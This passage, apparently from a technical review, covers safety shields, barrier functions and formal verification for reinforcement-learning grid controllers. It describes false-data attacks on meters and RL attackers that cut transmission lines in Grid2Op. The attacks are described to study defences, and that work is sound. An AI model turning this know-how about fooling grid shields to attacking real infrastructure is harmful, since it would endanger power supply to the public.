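Looking only one step ahead is also a problem in itself. Suppose $q$ can change by at most 0.05 per step, while clearing clouds can raise $p$ by up to 0.1 per step until it peaks at 1.8. The shield has an exact model and true readings, and allows for the largest possible rise in $p$ over the next step.

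| Step | $p$ | $q$ | Voltage | $q$ needed if $p$ rises again | Lowest $q$ within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.048 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 1.3 | −0.04 | 1.050 | −0.12 | −0.09 |
| 2 | 1.4 | −0.09 | 1.0515 | −0.20 | −0.14 |

At step 0 the policy proposes $q=-0.04$, and the shield accepts it because the next voltage cannot exceed 1.05. At step 1 no safe action is left. Lowering $q$ at full speed from step 0 would still have reached only $-0.10$ by step 2, when staying within the limit required $-0.12$, so the mistake was made before the table begins. Dalal and colleagues apply their method to systems where actions have fairly short-term consequences, and even then they tighten the limits slightly to leave room for inertia.

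### Planning past the next step

Dead ends like this one can be found in advance by working backwards. At the peak of $p=1.8$, the voltage limit requires $q\le-0.44$. One step earlier $p$ may have been 0.1 lower and $q$ can have been at most 0.05 higher, and so on back. This gives the condition

$$q \le 0.46-0.5p.$$

Every state that satisfies this condition has an allowed action after which the next state also satisfies it, because lowering $q$ by 0.05 exactly offsets the largest rise in $p$. A set of states with this property is called an *invariant set*. At $p=1.2$, the condition requires $q$ to be $-0.14$ or lower, although the voltage limit alone would allow $q$ up to 0.04. The filter in Tabas and Zhang's experiment, described earlier, confined actions to a precomputed set of this general type.

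Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, automated this kind of planning for more complicated rules. The designer writes the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events, and supplies a coarse finite-state model that covers everything the environment might do. An algorithm combines the two into a game. The environment chooses the next observation, the controller chooses the next action, and the controller loses if the rule is ever broken. Solving the game yields the states from which the controller can always avoid losing, and the shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to another such state.

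Their example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, users draw off at most 1 litre a second, and the valve must hold each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres if nobody draws water. A check that looked only one second ahead would allow the valve to open at 95 litres, even though the tank could overflow before the valve could close again.

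Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield never lets the rule be broken and never runs out of permitted actions. It blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model. The proofs hold for any learning algorithm, both during and after training. The shield has to stay on after training because a policy whose unsafe actions were always corrected may never have learned to avoid them.

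These guarantees depend on the model covering what the real system does. The construction counts any departure from the model as a win for the controller, so after a departure the shield treats every action as safe. A designer can avoid this by making the model allow more behaviour, but the shield then blocks more actions. Su and colleagues add that shields need detailed knowledge of the system's dynamics and limits, which makes them hard to scale to complex grids.

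### Barrier functions

Control engineers usually describe a safe set by a function $h(x)$ that is positive inside the set and zero at its edge. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define $h$ as a control barrier function if in every state $x$ some available action $u$ satisfies

$$\dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The condition lets $h$ fall quickly deep inside the safe set, more slowly near the edge, and not at all at the edge itself. Under mild smoothness conditions, any controller that obeys the inequality keeps the system inside the set. The shield solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find the least change to the proposed action that satisfies it.

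Discrete-time control has a similar condition. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses a version that amounts to $h_{t+1}\ge(1-s)h_t$, with $s$ between 0 and 1. For example, if $h=1.05-v$ and the present voltage is 1.03, the shield lets the next voltage rise to 1.05 when $s=1$, but only to 1.04 when $s=0.5$. A smaller $s$ makes the shield intervene earlier and more gently.

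Finding a valid $h$ is the difficult part. When $q$ moves slowly, $1.05-v$ is not a barrier function, because at step 1 of the table $h=0$ and no action can keep $h$ from becoming negative. The function $0.46-0.5p-q$ works, and it comes from the invariant set. The 2025 method also constructs its barrier functions from invariant sets, since deriving them directly is generally hard. If an engineer chooses $h$ carelessly, the optimisation may have no solution when the system needs one. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which a linear system's filter continues to have a solution despite actuator limits, and illustrates them on an aircraft model.

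Barrier functions offer some protection against small errors. Ames and colleagues show that if noise or modelling error pushes the system out of the safe set, the same inequality that normally keeps it inside drives it back. According to *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016), a system under disturbances stays within a somewhat larger set than the intended one. An engineer who knows how much larger that set is can give the shield a stricter limit than the real one.

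Su and colleagues nevertheless list barrier methods among those that encourage safety without guaranteeing it. The methods they classify build the barrier function into the learning process, so nothing enforces the inequality once the policy is running. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid Voltage Control* (Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) uses barrier functions in reinforcement learning for emergency load shedding on a simulated 39-bus grid. The theorem of Ames and colleagues applies to a controller that satisfies the inequality in every state it reaches. Training alone cannot ensure this, but a run-time filter can.

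### Learning the safe set from data

All these shields need a model of the grid, so they lose part of the intended benefit of model-free learning. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) tries to build an invariant set from recorded transitions instead. It assumes that the transition probabilities are a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. The method estimates the weights and subtracts an allowance for statistical error, which gives a cautious estimate of the chance that the system can stay inside a set for $N$ steps. It removes every state whose estimate is below $1-\epsilon$ and repeats the calculation until the set stops shrinking. It then uses a fresh batch of data to certify the result.

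If certification succeeds, then with a stated confidence, every state in the set has a policy that keeps the system inside the set for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. With $N=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the guaranteed chance of staying inside for a day of 288 five-minute steps is only $0.99^{288}$, or about 6 per cent. Raising this to 99 per cent would require an $\epsilon$ of about 1 in 29,000. Setting $N=288$ would cover the day directly, but the theorem would then require 288 independent datasets, one for each stage.

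The method also needs an initial safe set and a finite list of actions. Hashimoto and colleagues tested it on a modified version of MountainCar, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The shield eliminated violations in all 30 training runs. They divided the car's two state variables into a lattice of 6,000 points, but a lattice for ten voltages at 30 points each would have about 590 trillion points. The method also ends or restarts the run if the car leaves the certified set, and a grid operator cannot do either.

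### Policies that are stable by construction

Designers can also build a guarantee into the policy itself, usually with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like the energy of a pendulum with friction. If this quantity keeps decreasing wherever the system starts, the system must settle.

Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, found a Lyapunov function for controllers that respond only to the frequency at their own bus. The controller's response must be zero at nominal frequency and must increase with the deviation. They constrain the weights of a neural network so that it meets both conditions however it is trained. The grid then returns to a steady state from any starting point at which the voltage angles of connected buses differ by less than 90 degrees. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022)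 imposes a similar condition on controllers that respond to an accumulated error.

This guarantee depends unusually little on the grid model, because it holds for any generator inertia and any line layout. The proof does assume lossless lines, constant voltages and a simplified generator. A conventional governor's linear droop has the required shape, so the learned policy amounts to a better-shaped droop curve.

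The voltage version needs more information. Cui, Li and Zhang prove that controllers that repeatedly adjust $q$ in response to the local voltage deviation are stable near the rated voltage if each controller's slope stays below a bound that depends on the network. For the feeder, the bound is $2/0.05=40$. A slope of 10 halves the deviation at every step until the plant reaches its reactive limit, while a slope of 44 multiplies it by $-1.2$, so the voltage swings more widely each time. With many plants, a designer needs the whole matrix of sensitivities to compute the bounds, though smart-meter data collected over time can supply it. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) derives a less conservative condition for plants that can exchange information.

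None of these proofs shows that the system settles within its limits. At $p=2.1$, the plant would settle at $q=-0.5$ and the voltage at 1.059, which is steady but above the limit. A Lyapunov-constrained policy may therefore still need a shield.

### When the shield reads the same false data

Every reading so far has been true. Now an attacker changes the reading of $p$ from 1.5 to 1.2, and the policy proposes $q=0$. The shield predicts a voltage of 1.048 and accepts the action, but the real voltage is 1.06. The shield has not malfunctioned, since its calculation would be correct if $p$ were 1.2.

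More sophisticated shields are also vulnerable to a false reading. Malik's simulation starts from the observation, the linear model of Dalal and colleagues starts from the measured value of the safety quantity, and the filter of Ames and colleagues needs the state $x$. With the false reading, the invariant set for slow-moving $q$ would require $q\le-0.14$, and at $q=-0.14$ the real voltage is still 1.053. A stable policy has the same weakness. If an attacker makes the plant's voltmeter read 0.06 too low, a true voltage of 1.06 appears as 1.00, and a policy designed to do nothing at the rated voltage leaves the true voltage at 1.06.

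A shield that reads the same false data as the policy fails together with it, so the two are not independent layers of defence. If a policy proposes an unsafe action once in 100 steps and a shield misses one unsafe action in 1,000, unsafe actions get through once in 100,000 steps only if the two errors are independent. An attacker who controls a shared meter can cause both errors at once. Comparing the meters with one another may not catch the attack, because coordinated false readings can pass the operator's consistency check.

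### Margins for error

The simplest remedy is to design the shield to allow for errors in the reading. If the true $p$ can exceed the reading by up to 0.3, the shield chooses a $q$ that is safe in the worst case.

| Reading of $p$ | Highest $q$ allowed, no margin | Highest $q$ allowed, margin of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.04 | −0.20 |
| 1.5 | −0.20 | −0.44 |
| 1.8 | −0.44 | None (−0.68 needed) |

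In the first row, the attack fails because the false reading of 1.2 now leads to $q\le-0.2$, which is safe at the true value of 1.5. The other two rows show the drawback when there is no attack. An accurate reading of 1.5 now requires $q\le-0.44$. At an accurate reading of 1.8, no available $q$ is low enough, so the operator has to cut solar output by one eighth, to 1.575, even though the plant could have met the limit at full output.

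The margin also has to be large enough to cover the error in the reading. If the true value is 1.7 and the reading is 1.2, the shield allows $q=-0.2$ and the voltage reaches 1.058. Physical knowledge is the safest basis for a margin. For instance, if the plant's hardware cannot produce more than 1.8, the shield can ignore the reading and hold $q$ at $-0.44$, which is safe at any output. But the plant then absorbs reactive power all day, even when the voltage is low.

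### Independent sensors

A second source of information, such as a voltmeter in the feeder, can make the margin much smaller. A voltage of 1.06 at $q=0$ implies $p=1.5$, which contradicts the false reading of 1.2. If the voltmeter is accurate to 0.002, it determines $p$ to within 0.05, and with that margin a correct reading of 1.5 requires a $q$ of only $-0.24$. This works only if the attacker cannot also falsify the voltmeter's reading.

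Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, worked out how much sensor redundancy is necessary. Their attacker knows everything about the system, including its defences, and can make up to $s$ sensors show any value. Suppose for simplicity that each meter measures $p$ by itself. With $2s+1$ meters, the shield can always identify the true value. With $s+1$, it can narrow the possibilities to a finite list that includes the true value, and with fewer it may be unable to detect the attack.

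If an attacker has falsified one of three meters and they read 1.2, 1.5 and 1.5, the true value is 1.5. If there are only two meters, one of them falsified, and they read 1.2 and 1.5, either could be right, so the shield picks a $q$ that is safe for both, $-0.2$ or lower. The attacker can no longer cause an overvoltage but can still make the false meter read 2.5. No $q$ is then safe for both values, and the operator must cut solar output unnecessarily.

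*Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to nonlinear systems. Its guarantee holds as long as one action is safe for every remaining possibility. In the example with 2.5, no such action exists. In the paper's flight test, a drone with this kind of shield stayed out of unsafe regions while one of its two sensor units was under attack.

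This would be difficult to scale up to a transmission grid because the basic method considers every group of sensors that might be uncorrupted. In the 300-bus system from the previous section, with 1,122 meters, 10 of them false, there are about $8\times10^{23}$ such groups. The method also assumes that the attacker can reach only some of the sensors. Ten meters that send data over one compromised link offer little more protection than one. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work on attackers who can disable existing filters by corrupting every sensor at once.

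### Relays and limits on speed

A relay does not depend on the shared link because it measures the voltage locally. In the attack above, a relay that disconnects the solar plant at 1.055 removes both $p$ and $q$, and the voltage returns to 1.00. The relay cannot prevent the overvoltage, but it limits its duration. However, the plant's output is lost, which may have been the attacker's aim.

Disconnection can also make an overvoltage worse, so relays must suit the plants they protect. A plant with $p=0.5$ and $q=-0.5$ lowers the feeder's voltage by 0.005, so disconnecting it raises the voltage by the same amount. The same thing happened on a large scale in the Iberian blackout.

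Limiting how fast commands can change gives operators and detectors time to respond. If $q$ can rise by at most 0.05 per step, a policy acting on false data can raise the voltage by only 0.0025 per step. From 1.04, the voltage takes four steps to reach the limit of 1.05. If it starts at 1.05, the first step exceeds the limit, so a rate limit is useful only with a margin below the voltage limit.

A speed limit also slows the shield. The slow movement of $q$ created the dead end and lowered the safe value at $p=1.2$ from 0.04 to $-0.14$. On this feeder, the limit can apply only to increases in $q$, with decreases taking effect immediately, because even the lowest $q$ cannot push the voltage below its lower limit. Where both directions are dangerous, as with frequency, letting the shield respond faster also lets false data do harm sooner.

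## Formal verification of trained controllers

A formal proof shows that a trained policy gives no forbidden output for any input in a stated range. The range is usually a box of inputs, such as all voltage readings within 2 per cent of the present ones. The proof covers inputs that an attacker might pick but testers might never try, whereas a test run shows only what the controller did in one situation.

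A proof can cover a single decision by the network or the whole closed loop, in which the policy and the physical system affect each other over time. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call the first step-wise verification and the second multi-step verification. They warn that a policy can pass the step-wise check at every step and still fail, because small errors accumulate. Nearly all mature tools do step-wise verification.

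### Bounding a network's output

Most of these networks alternate linear layers with the function relu(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Here is a very small network with one input:

$$y=\mathrm{relu}(x+1)-\mathrm{relu}(x).$$

For x between 0 and 1, neither ReLU receives a negative number, so y = (x+1) − x = 1. Interval arithmetic, the simplest way to bound a network, computes a range for each part separately. The range is 1 to 2 for relu(x+1) and 0 to 1 for relu(x), which gives a range of 0 to 2 for y. This range is correct but wider than necessary, because the calculation ignores that both terms contain the same x and allows x to be 0 in one term and 1 in the other.

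Linear relaxation keeps x in the formula. A ReLU whose argument never changes sign is already a straight line, so for x between 0 and 1 the method returns exactly 1. If the argument z can run from a negative number ℓ to a positive number u, the verifier encloses the ReLU between two lines:

$$\alpha z\ \le\ \mathrm{relu}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u}{u-\ell}\,(z-\ell),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

Any slope α in that range gives a valid lower line, so the verifier can search for the one that gives the tightest bound. If x ranges from −2 to 1, both ReLUs can switch on or off. With α = 1/3, relu(x+1) is at least (x+1)/3, and relu(x) is at most (x+2)/3, so y is at least −1/3. A similar calculation with α = 2/3 shows that y is at most 4/3, while its true range is 0 to 1.

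If safety requires y to stay below 1.2, this bound is too loose to prove safety. Branch and bound splits the input range in two and bounds y on each half. From −2 to −0.5, relu(x) is 0 and y is at most 0.5. From −0.5 to 1, relu(x+1) equals x+1 and y is at most 1. Both bounds are below 1.2, which completes the proof.

| Method | Bounds on y, x from 0 to 1 | Bounds on y, x from −2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
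| True range | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Interval arithmetic | 0 to 2 | −1 to 2 |
| Linear relaxation | 1 | −0.33 to 1.33 |
| Linear relaxation, one split | Not needed | 0 to 1 |

The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN combines these two ideas. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe how it works on control problems in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. It first searches for a counterexample by following gradients, which takes little computation and often settles the question. If it finds none, it computes a bound over the whole box. If the bound is inconclusive, it splits the box, usually along the input that contributes most to the looseness of the bound. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of sub-boxes at once. The run ends with a proof or a counterexample, unless the time limit expires first and leaves the question open.

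An older approach hands the network to a general-purpose optimiser. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, give each ReLU a variable r that is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off, and describe its output z with four inequalities:

$$z\ge0,\quad z\ge\hat z,\quad z\le \hat z_{\max}\,r,\quad z\le\hat z-\hat z_{\min}(1-r),$$

where $\hat z$ is the ReLU's argument and the other two symbols are bounds on it. Setting r = 0 forces z to 0, and setting r = 1 forces it to equal $\hat z$. The small network has four on-off patterns. One is impossible, since x+1 cannot be negative while x is positive, and the other three together give the exact range of 0 to 1.

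This mixed-integer encoding is exact, but each added ReLU can double the number of activation patterns. A network with two hidden layers of 128 ReLUs each has up to 2²⁵⁶ patterns, or about 10⁷⁷. Solvers rule out most patterns without trying them, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Li and colleagues add that these solvers make little use of graphics processors. Branch and bound has the same worst case but often finishes much sooner.

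### What one-step proofs have covered on grids

A step-wise proof suits an observation attack because the box can be the set of readings the attacker can produce. If the same switching action scores highest throughout the box, no falsified reading in the box can change the policy's action. This is useful for policies that pick the highest-scoring action from a list, since the smoothness bound discussed earlier does not apply to them.

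However, the check is bound to fail near the policy's decision boundaries, and any policy that opens a line in some conditions and leaves it closed in others has such a boundary. Near it, safety depends on whether both actions are safe, which cannot be determined from the network's weights.

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis encountered a version of this problem in what they believe to be the first verification of neural networks for power systems. Their networks label operating points as safe or unsafe based on the N-1 criterion and small-signal stability (whether the grid settles after a small disturbance). The verifier searches the neighbourhood of a given point for the place where the "safe" score exceeds the "unsafe" score by the smallest margin. If that margin is positive, every point in the neighbourhood gets the same label. If it is not, a change of label may still be correct, because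 the true boundary of the safe region may run through the neighbourhood. They therefore compute the true label of each point the verifier finds, and count it as an error only if the network mislabelled it.

They demonstrated the method on test grids of 9, 14 and 162 buses. On the 9-bus grid, retraining the network with the errors the verifier found made it more accurate and more robust. None of these networks controls anything, so a wrong label misleads an operator, who may still notice the error.

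Maiti and Dey (2024), in *Smart Grid Security*, train a policy with model-free reinforcement learning and describe it as formally verified. During an attack, the policy decides when to disconnect loads or trip generators. It observes generator frequencies, line flows and the output of attack detectors, and it issues breaker commands and generator power settings. They applied the method to grid models with 14, 37 and 39 buses but do not report the size of the neural network. Verification took 20 minutes with NNV, a tool that tracks sets of possible values through a neural network layer by layer.

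The check established less than its description suggests. The published algorithm takes a set of observations, with frequencies of up to 80 hertz, and computes the range of the network's final layer. It then tests whether this range overlaps with an unsafe set, defined as frequencies outside 58 to 62 hertz. But the network outputs commands, and the frequency depends on how the grid responds to them. The algorithm contains no equations for that response, so as described it can bound only the commands. The evidence that the frequency stays within limits comes from simulation.

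The learned policy performed well in simulation. In one attack on the 39-bus grid with conventional protection, falsified flow readings drove the frequency past 62 hertz in about three seconds, even though the protection had tripped all generation half a second earlier. The learned policy tripped 15 per cent of generation after 1.1 seconds, and the frequency returned to its normal range. Maiti and Dey trained the policy on one type of attack at a time and acknowledge that it may do worse when several happen together.

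The result also depends on which frequencies count as unsafe. The verifier could produce counterexamples when the unsafe set was anything outside 59.5 to 60.5 hertz, the range the policy was trained to maintain. Maiti and Dey then widened the limits to 58 and 62 hertz, the levels at which customers' equipment suffers damage, and found no counterexamples. By the relay settings they list, automatic load shedding begins at 59.3 hertz and has passed its third stage at 58.3, so a grid could stay within the wider limits while many of its customers had no power.

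### Proofs about the closed loop

A proof that covers several time steps needs equations for the grid as well as the network's weights, so verification requires the model that model-free training avoided. Li and colleagues combine the policy and the physics into one formula and pass it to alpha-beta-CROWN, which can bound it by the same method even when it contains products and sines as well as ReLUs.

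The most direct method is reachability analysis. It starts from a set of possible states, computes a set guaranteed to contain every next state, and repeats the computation from that new set. If none of these sets overlaps a forbidden region, the system is safe for the number of steps computed.

The voltage controller from the last section shows how computed bounds can become too loose. With a slope of 10, it halves the voltage deviation at every step. If the deviation starts between −0.04 and 0.04, interval arithmetic gives the correction a range of −0.02 to 0.02. Because this method ignores how the correction depends on the deviation, it allows a new deviation of up to 0.06. After five steps the computed range extends to 0.30, although the true deviation cannot exceed 0.00125. Linear relaxation preserves the dependence within a step, but many tools enclose the result in a simple shape before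 starting the next step, and the excess accumulates.

A Lyapunov function lets a verifier prove that a system is stable without following it through time. The verifier takes a candidate function V, which may itself be a neural network, and checks one step from every state in a box. For each state, it must show either that V is at least some level ρ, or that V falls by a fixed fraction and the next state is still in the box. A system that starts in the box with V below ρ then stays there and settles. States with V at or above ρ are exempt because the verifier accepts only boxes, while the region in which V decreases usually has a curved edge. A similar check on a barrier function proves that the system never leaves the safe set, but not that it settles.

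Li and colleagues also give a version for bounded disturbances, and a measurement error can be treated as one. Suppose that at every step

$$V(x_{t+1})\le(1-\kappa)\,V(x_t)+\psi(w_t),$$

where κ is the fraction by which V would otherwise fall and ψ is the most that the disturbance w can add. If ψ never exceeds κρ, V never rises above ρ. In the voltage example, let V be the size of the deviation and e the error of the voltmeter. The controller then gives

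$$|d_{t+1}|\le0.5\,|d_t|+0.5\,|e_t|,$$

so κ is 0.5 and the condition is simply that the error never exceeds ρ. With a limit of 0.05, the plant tolerates any falsification of up to 0.05, even one that changes at every step, provided it has enough reactive power in reserve. The attack in the last section made the meter read 0.06 too low. It falls outside the condition, and it does cause an overvoltage.

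Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, address systems whose equations are unknown. They identify a model from recorded data, train a neural controller and a neural Lyapunov function together, and check the result with an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula. They assume that the true dynamics are a weighted sum of known functions with unknown weights. Exact data then determine the model, but if the data are imperfect, the proof must hold for every model consistent with the measurements.

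Two limits of the method would also apply to a grid. The proof covers only a bounded region, because the general problem is undecidable once the equations contain sines, as power-flow equations do. The solver is also too conservative very close to the equilibrium, so a separate analysis of the linearised system covers that part.

### Proofs for a controller that misreads the state

The work closest to an observation attack concerns aircraft and rovers. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, take a fixed controller π that acts on an estimate of the state, and let an adversary choose the error e in that estimate at every moment, within a stated bound. The physics still follows the true state:

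$$\dot x=f(x,\ \pi(x+e),\ d),$$

where d stands for other disturbances. Apart from running in continuous time, this is the setting of the observation attacks described earlier. The difference lies in the question, which is now whether any sequence of errors can cause a failure, rather than how much reward the attacker can remove.

Hamilton-Jacobi analysis checks whether an adversary can drive the system to failure before a deadline. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest failure, negative if the system has already failed. For each state on a grid, the method computes the smallest value of l that the adversary can bring about before the deadline. It starts at the deadline, where this value is l itself, and steps back through time. The system is provably safe when it starts from any state whose final computed value is positive. If the controller is a neural network, alpha-beta-CROWN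 first bounds its output at each grid point over all permitted errors. The analysis then lets the adversary pick any output within those bounds, which makes the result cautious but keeps it valid.

In the aircraft case, a camera and a neural network estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline of the runway, and a simple steering rule acts on the estimate. Lin and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds if the errors in the estimate stay within a bound that covers 99.68 per cent of those seen in testing. Each calculation took two seconds or less. When they widened the bound to cover slightly more of the errors, the original steering rule was no longer safe, and they used the method to find safe settings for the rule.

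For a rover with a neural controller, bounding the network took about 30 minutes and the backward calculation took another 20 seconds. In tests of a rover with a conventional controller, 10,000 random simulations from each starting state missed many of the unsafe states that the proof identified.

Lin and colleagues also compared their method with NNV 2.0 on a network with two hidden layers of 128 ReLUs. NNV's unsafe region was 1.9 times as large as theirs for a horizon of 0.5 seconds and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds, so the excess grew with the horizon. NNV needed about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while their method took 27 seconds on a graphics processor.

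One of two difficulties in applying this to a power grid is bounding the error. The aircraft's bound covered 99.68 per cent of the errors recorded without an attack, but an attacker has no reason to stay within it. As explained earlier, a bound that holds against an attacker has to come from protected meters or physical limits.

The other difficulty is the size of the lattice, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 points per variable, the aircraft's three variables need a million points, and the rover's four, including time, need 100 million. The 39-bus test grid has ten generators, so even a model with only an angle and a frequency for each would need 10⁴⁰ points.

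### Limits of scale

Research on neural energy functions shows where power grid studies currently rely on sampling instead of rigorous checking. An energy function is a Lyapunov function for the grid itself, used to judge whether it will recover from a fault. In *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis*, Han, Xu and Zhang (2025) build one from nine small networks, shared among all the generators, loads, lines and pairs of buses. Each network has three hidden layers, whose widths are 8, 8 and 16 times its number of inputs. The energy must never increase as the grid's state changes, apart from a small tolerance near equilibrium.

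They checked this condition formally on small grids, starting at 6 buses. The proof has to cover unknown equipment parameters as well as the grid's state, so even a 6-bus grid with two generators and seven lines has 32 variables. For grids with 50 or more buses they relied on sampling, because the computation needed for a formal check rises steeply with grid size. For the final validation they also drew 100 million samples for each of 100 grids with at least 200 buses.

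Han and colleagues argue that the rigorous results on small grids make the property almost certain on larger ones, since the same networks appear in both. This is a reasonable argument, but an extrapolation. In a 200-bus grid with 50 generators, the state alone has 299 variables, and testing every combination of just two values per variable would take about 10⁹⁰ samples.

Switching makes verification even harder because a control program with k possible branches has kᴴ possible sequences of decisions over H steps, as Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025) point out in *RampoNN*. A grid policy that might choose any of ten switching actions every five minutes has 10¹² possible sequences in one hour. *RampoNN* bounds many sequences together and discards the groups that are provably safe, which helps only if large groups are safe. The method made the search for faults up to 98 per cent faster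 on a water tank and a car engine.

Each switching action, like each lost line, also changes the grid's equations. Maiti and Dey needed 20 minutes to verify a neural network without any grid model. At that rate, checking each of the 186 single-line losses in the largest RL2Grid network separately would take two and a half days on one machine, and checking the 17,205 double losses would take about eight months. Retraining the policy changes its weights and invalidates all of these proofs, so a policy that keeps learning in service would need to be verified again after every update.

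Some measures that make a policy more robust also make it harder to verify. Earlier experiments showed that a memory of past observations can help a policy withstand false readings. But Marzari and colleagues explain that a proof must then cover every memory state that a real history of observations could produce, and no known method describes that set accurately for large networks. The usual approximations include states that could never occur, so they raise false alarms.

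Few closed-loop proofs appear to exist for reinforcement-learning policies on power grids. Marzari and colleagues compare verification tools on policies that steer aircraft, balance a pole and land a spacecraft, and they cover only step-wise checks. They note that multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks. Frequency control on a small grid would be a natural first case for a closed-loop proof, since it involves few variables and no switching.

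Methods that give weaker guarantees scale better. Some bound the probability of an unsafe action instead of ruling it out, and others map where in the input space the unsafe actions lie. On an aircraft collision-avoidance network, an exact map took 6,352 seconds to compute, while an approximate method covered about 90 per cent of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds. Operators could use such a map to decide when to hand control to a fallback controller. Under attack, however, a low probability of unsafe actions is less reassuring because it assumes random inputs. An attacker can deliberately choose an unsafe input, including one from the roughly 10 per cent of the unsafe region that the approximate method missed.

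### Verifying the shield instead

Given these limits, an engineer might leave the policy unverified and instead prove properties of the safety shield or the fallback controller. For the solar feeder in the last section, comparing the largest rise in solar output with the fastest possible cut in reactive power was enough to prove that a safe action always remains. That proof does not involve a neural network, so it still holds however often the policy is retrained.

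More complicated shields can also be verified without analyzing the policy. To verify a control barrier function, alpha-beta-CROWN has to show that every safe state has an available action that satisfies the barrier condition. When the action enters the equations linearly, testing the extreme actions is enough.

If the fallback controller is a simple rule, such as a governor's droop, a Lyapunov function can establish the set of states from which it can recover the grid. The handover must happen while the grid is still inside that set, so the proof must also cover the monitor that triggers the handover and the longest delay before it acts.

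Marzari and colleagues are less optimistic about shields whose safety certificate is itself a neural network, because they think these shields only move the verification problem from the policy to the certificate. Simple certificates avoid this problem but tend to be conservative, and a shield that often overrides the policy loses much of what the policy learned. Large grids are also still a problem, because a barrier function for a whole transmission grid has as many variables as the grid.

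Proving that a safe action always exists is usually easier than proving that a neural network with tens of thousands of weights always chooses one. Both proofs depend on the grid model and on a bound for the measurement error.

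## Simulated attacks on controllers that switch transmission lines

Closed-loop proofs for grid policies are rare, so most evidence about switching policies under attack comes from simulation, much of it from one simulator, Grid2Op. In these experiments, an attacker either cuts lines or falsifies the controller's inputs. Controllers that complete almost every test without an attack often fail within hours under attack. Some controllers that use no learning fail almost as badly, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm comes from the learned policy.

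### The simulator and the contests

The French transmission operator RTE launched a series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network in 2019 and provided the simulator Grid2Op for the later rounds. As van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) explain in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the entries, Grid2Op advances in five-minute steps. At each step the controller observes the grid's layout, the flow on every line, and all generation and demand. It can then rearrange the connections inside a substation, open or close a line, change the output of generators or, on some grids, use batteries. By default it can alter one substation and one line per step, and must wait before altering the same one again.

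In Grid2Op, an overloaded line disconnects automatically after a few steps, or at once if the overload is severe. The run ends early if the grid splits or if any load or generator loses its connection. Researchers usually call this a blackout, even if only one substation's customers are cut off. Grid2Op balances supply and demand and controls the voltage, so the controller's job is to stop overloads before they spread. Most studies count the steps a controller survives, but this count doesn't show how many customers would have lost power.

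The first contest used a 14-bus test grid and allowed only switching. In 2020 the organisers moved to a grid of 36 substations, about a third of a standard 118-bus system, and later that year they added an opponent that disconnects lines. Few of the entries rely on a learned policy alone. Every design in the survey includes hand-written rules, such as taking no action until a line is close to its rating, and almost all contest entries test a shortlist of actions in the simulator before choosing one. These controllers therefore rely on a model while they run, even if their policies come from model-free training.

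### Attacks that cut lines

Pan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to attack the contest winners. They trained an attacker to disconnect lines and rewarded it for lowering the controller's reward. In this physical disturbance attack, the attacker could cut one line every 50 steps, or about every four hours, and could choose from only about a sixth of the lines. Pan and colleagues excluded lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout.

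They tested two winners of 2020 contests, the KAIST and PARL agents, on 10 scenarios of up to 864 steps (three days). The table gives the average number of steps survived. The grids differ from row to row, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Grid and controller | No attack | Random cuts | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses, KAIST agent | 813 | 343 | 160 |
| 36 substations, KAIST agent | 738 | 55 | 35 |
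| 36 substations, PARL agent | 864 | 104 | 7 |

In most runs, the learned attacker had to cut only one line to make the grid fail. The PARL agent kept the grid running for an average of only 35 minutes, even though one of the contest tracks it had won included an opponent that cut lines.

On the larger grids, however, the attacker's skill explains little of the damage. The KAIST agent lost 703 steps to the learned attacker and 683 to random cuts, so almost any cut from the list would do similar damage. Skill mattered more on the 14-bus grid, where random cuts caused about 72 per cent as much loss as the learned attacker. In one example there, the learned attacker's cut overloaded three lines at once, while a random cut typically overloaded none.

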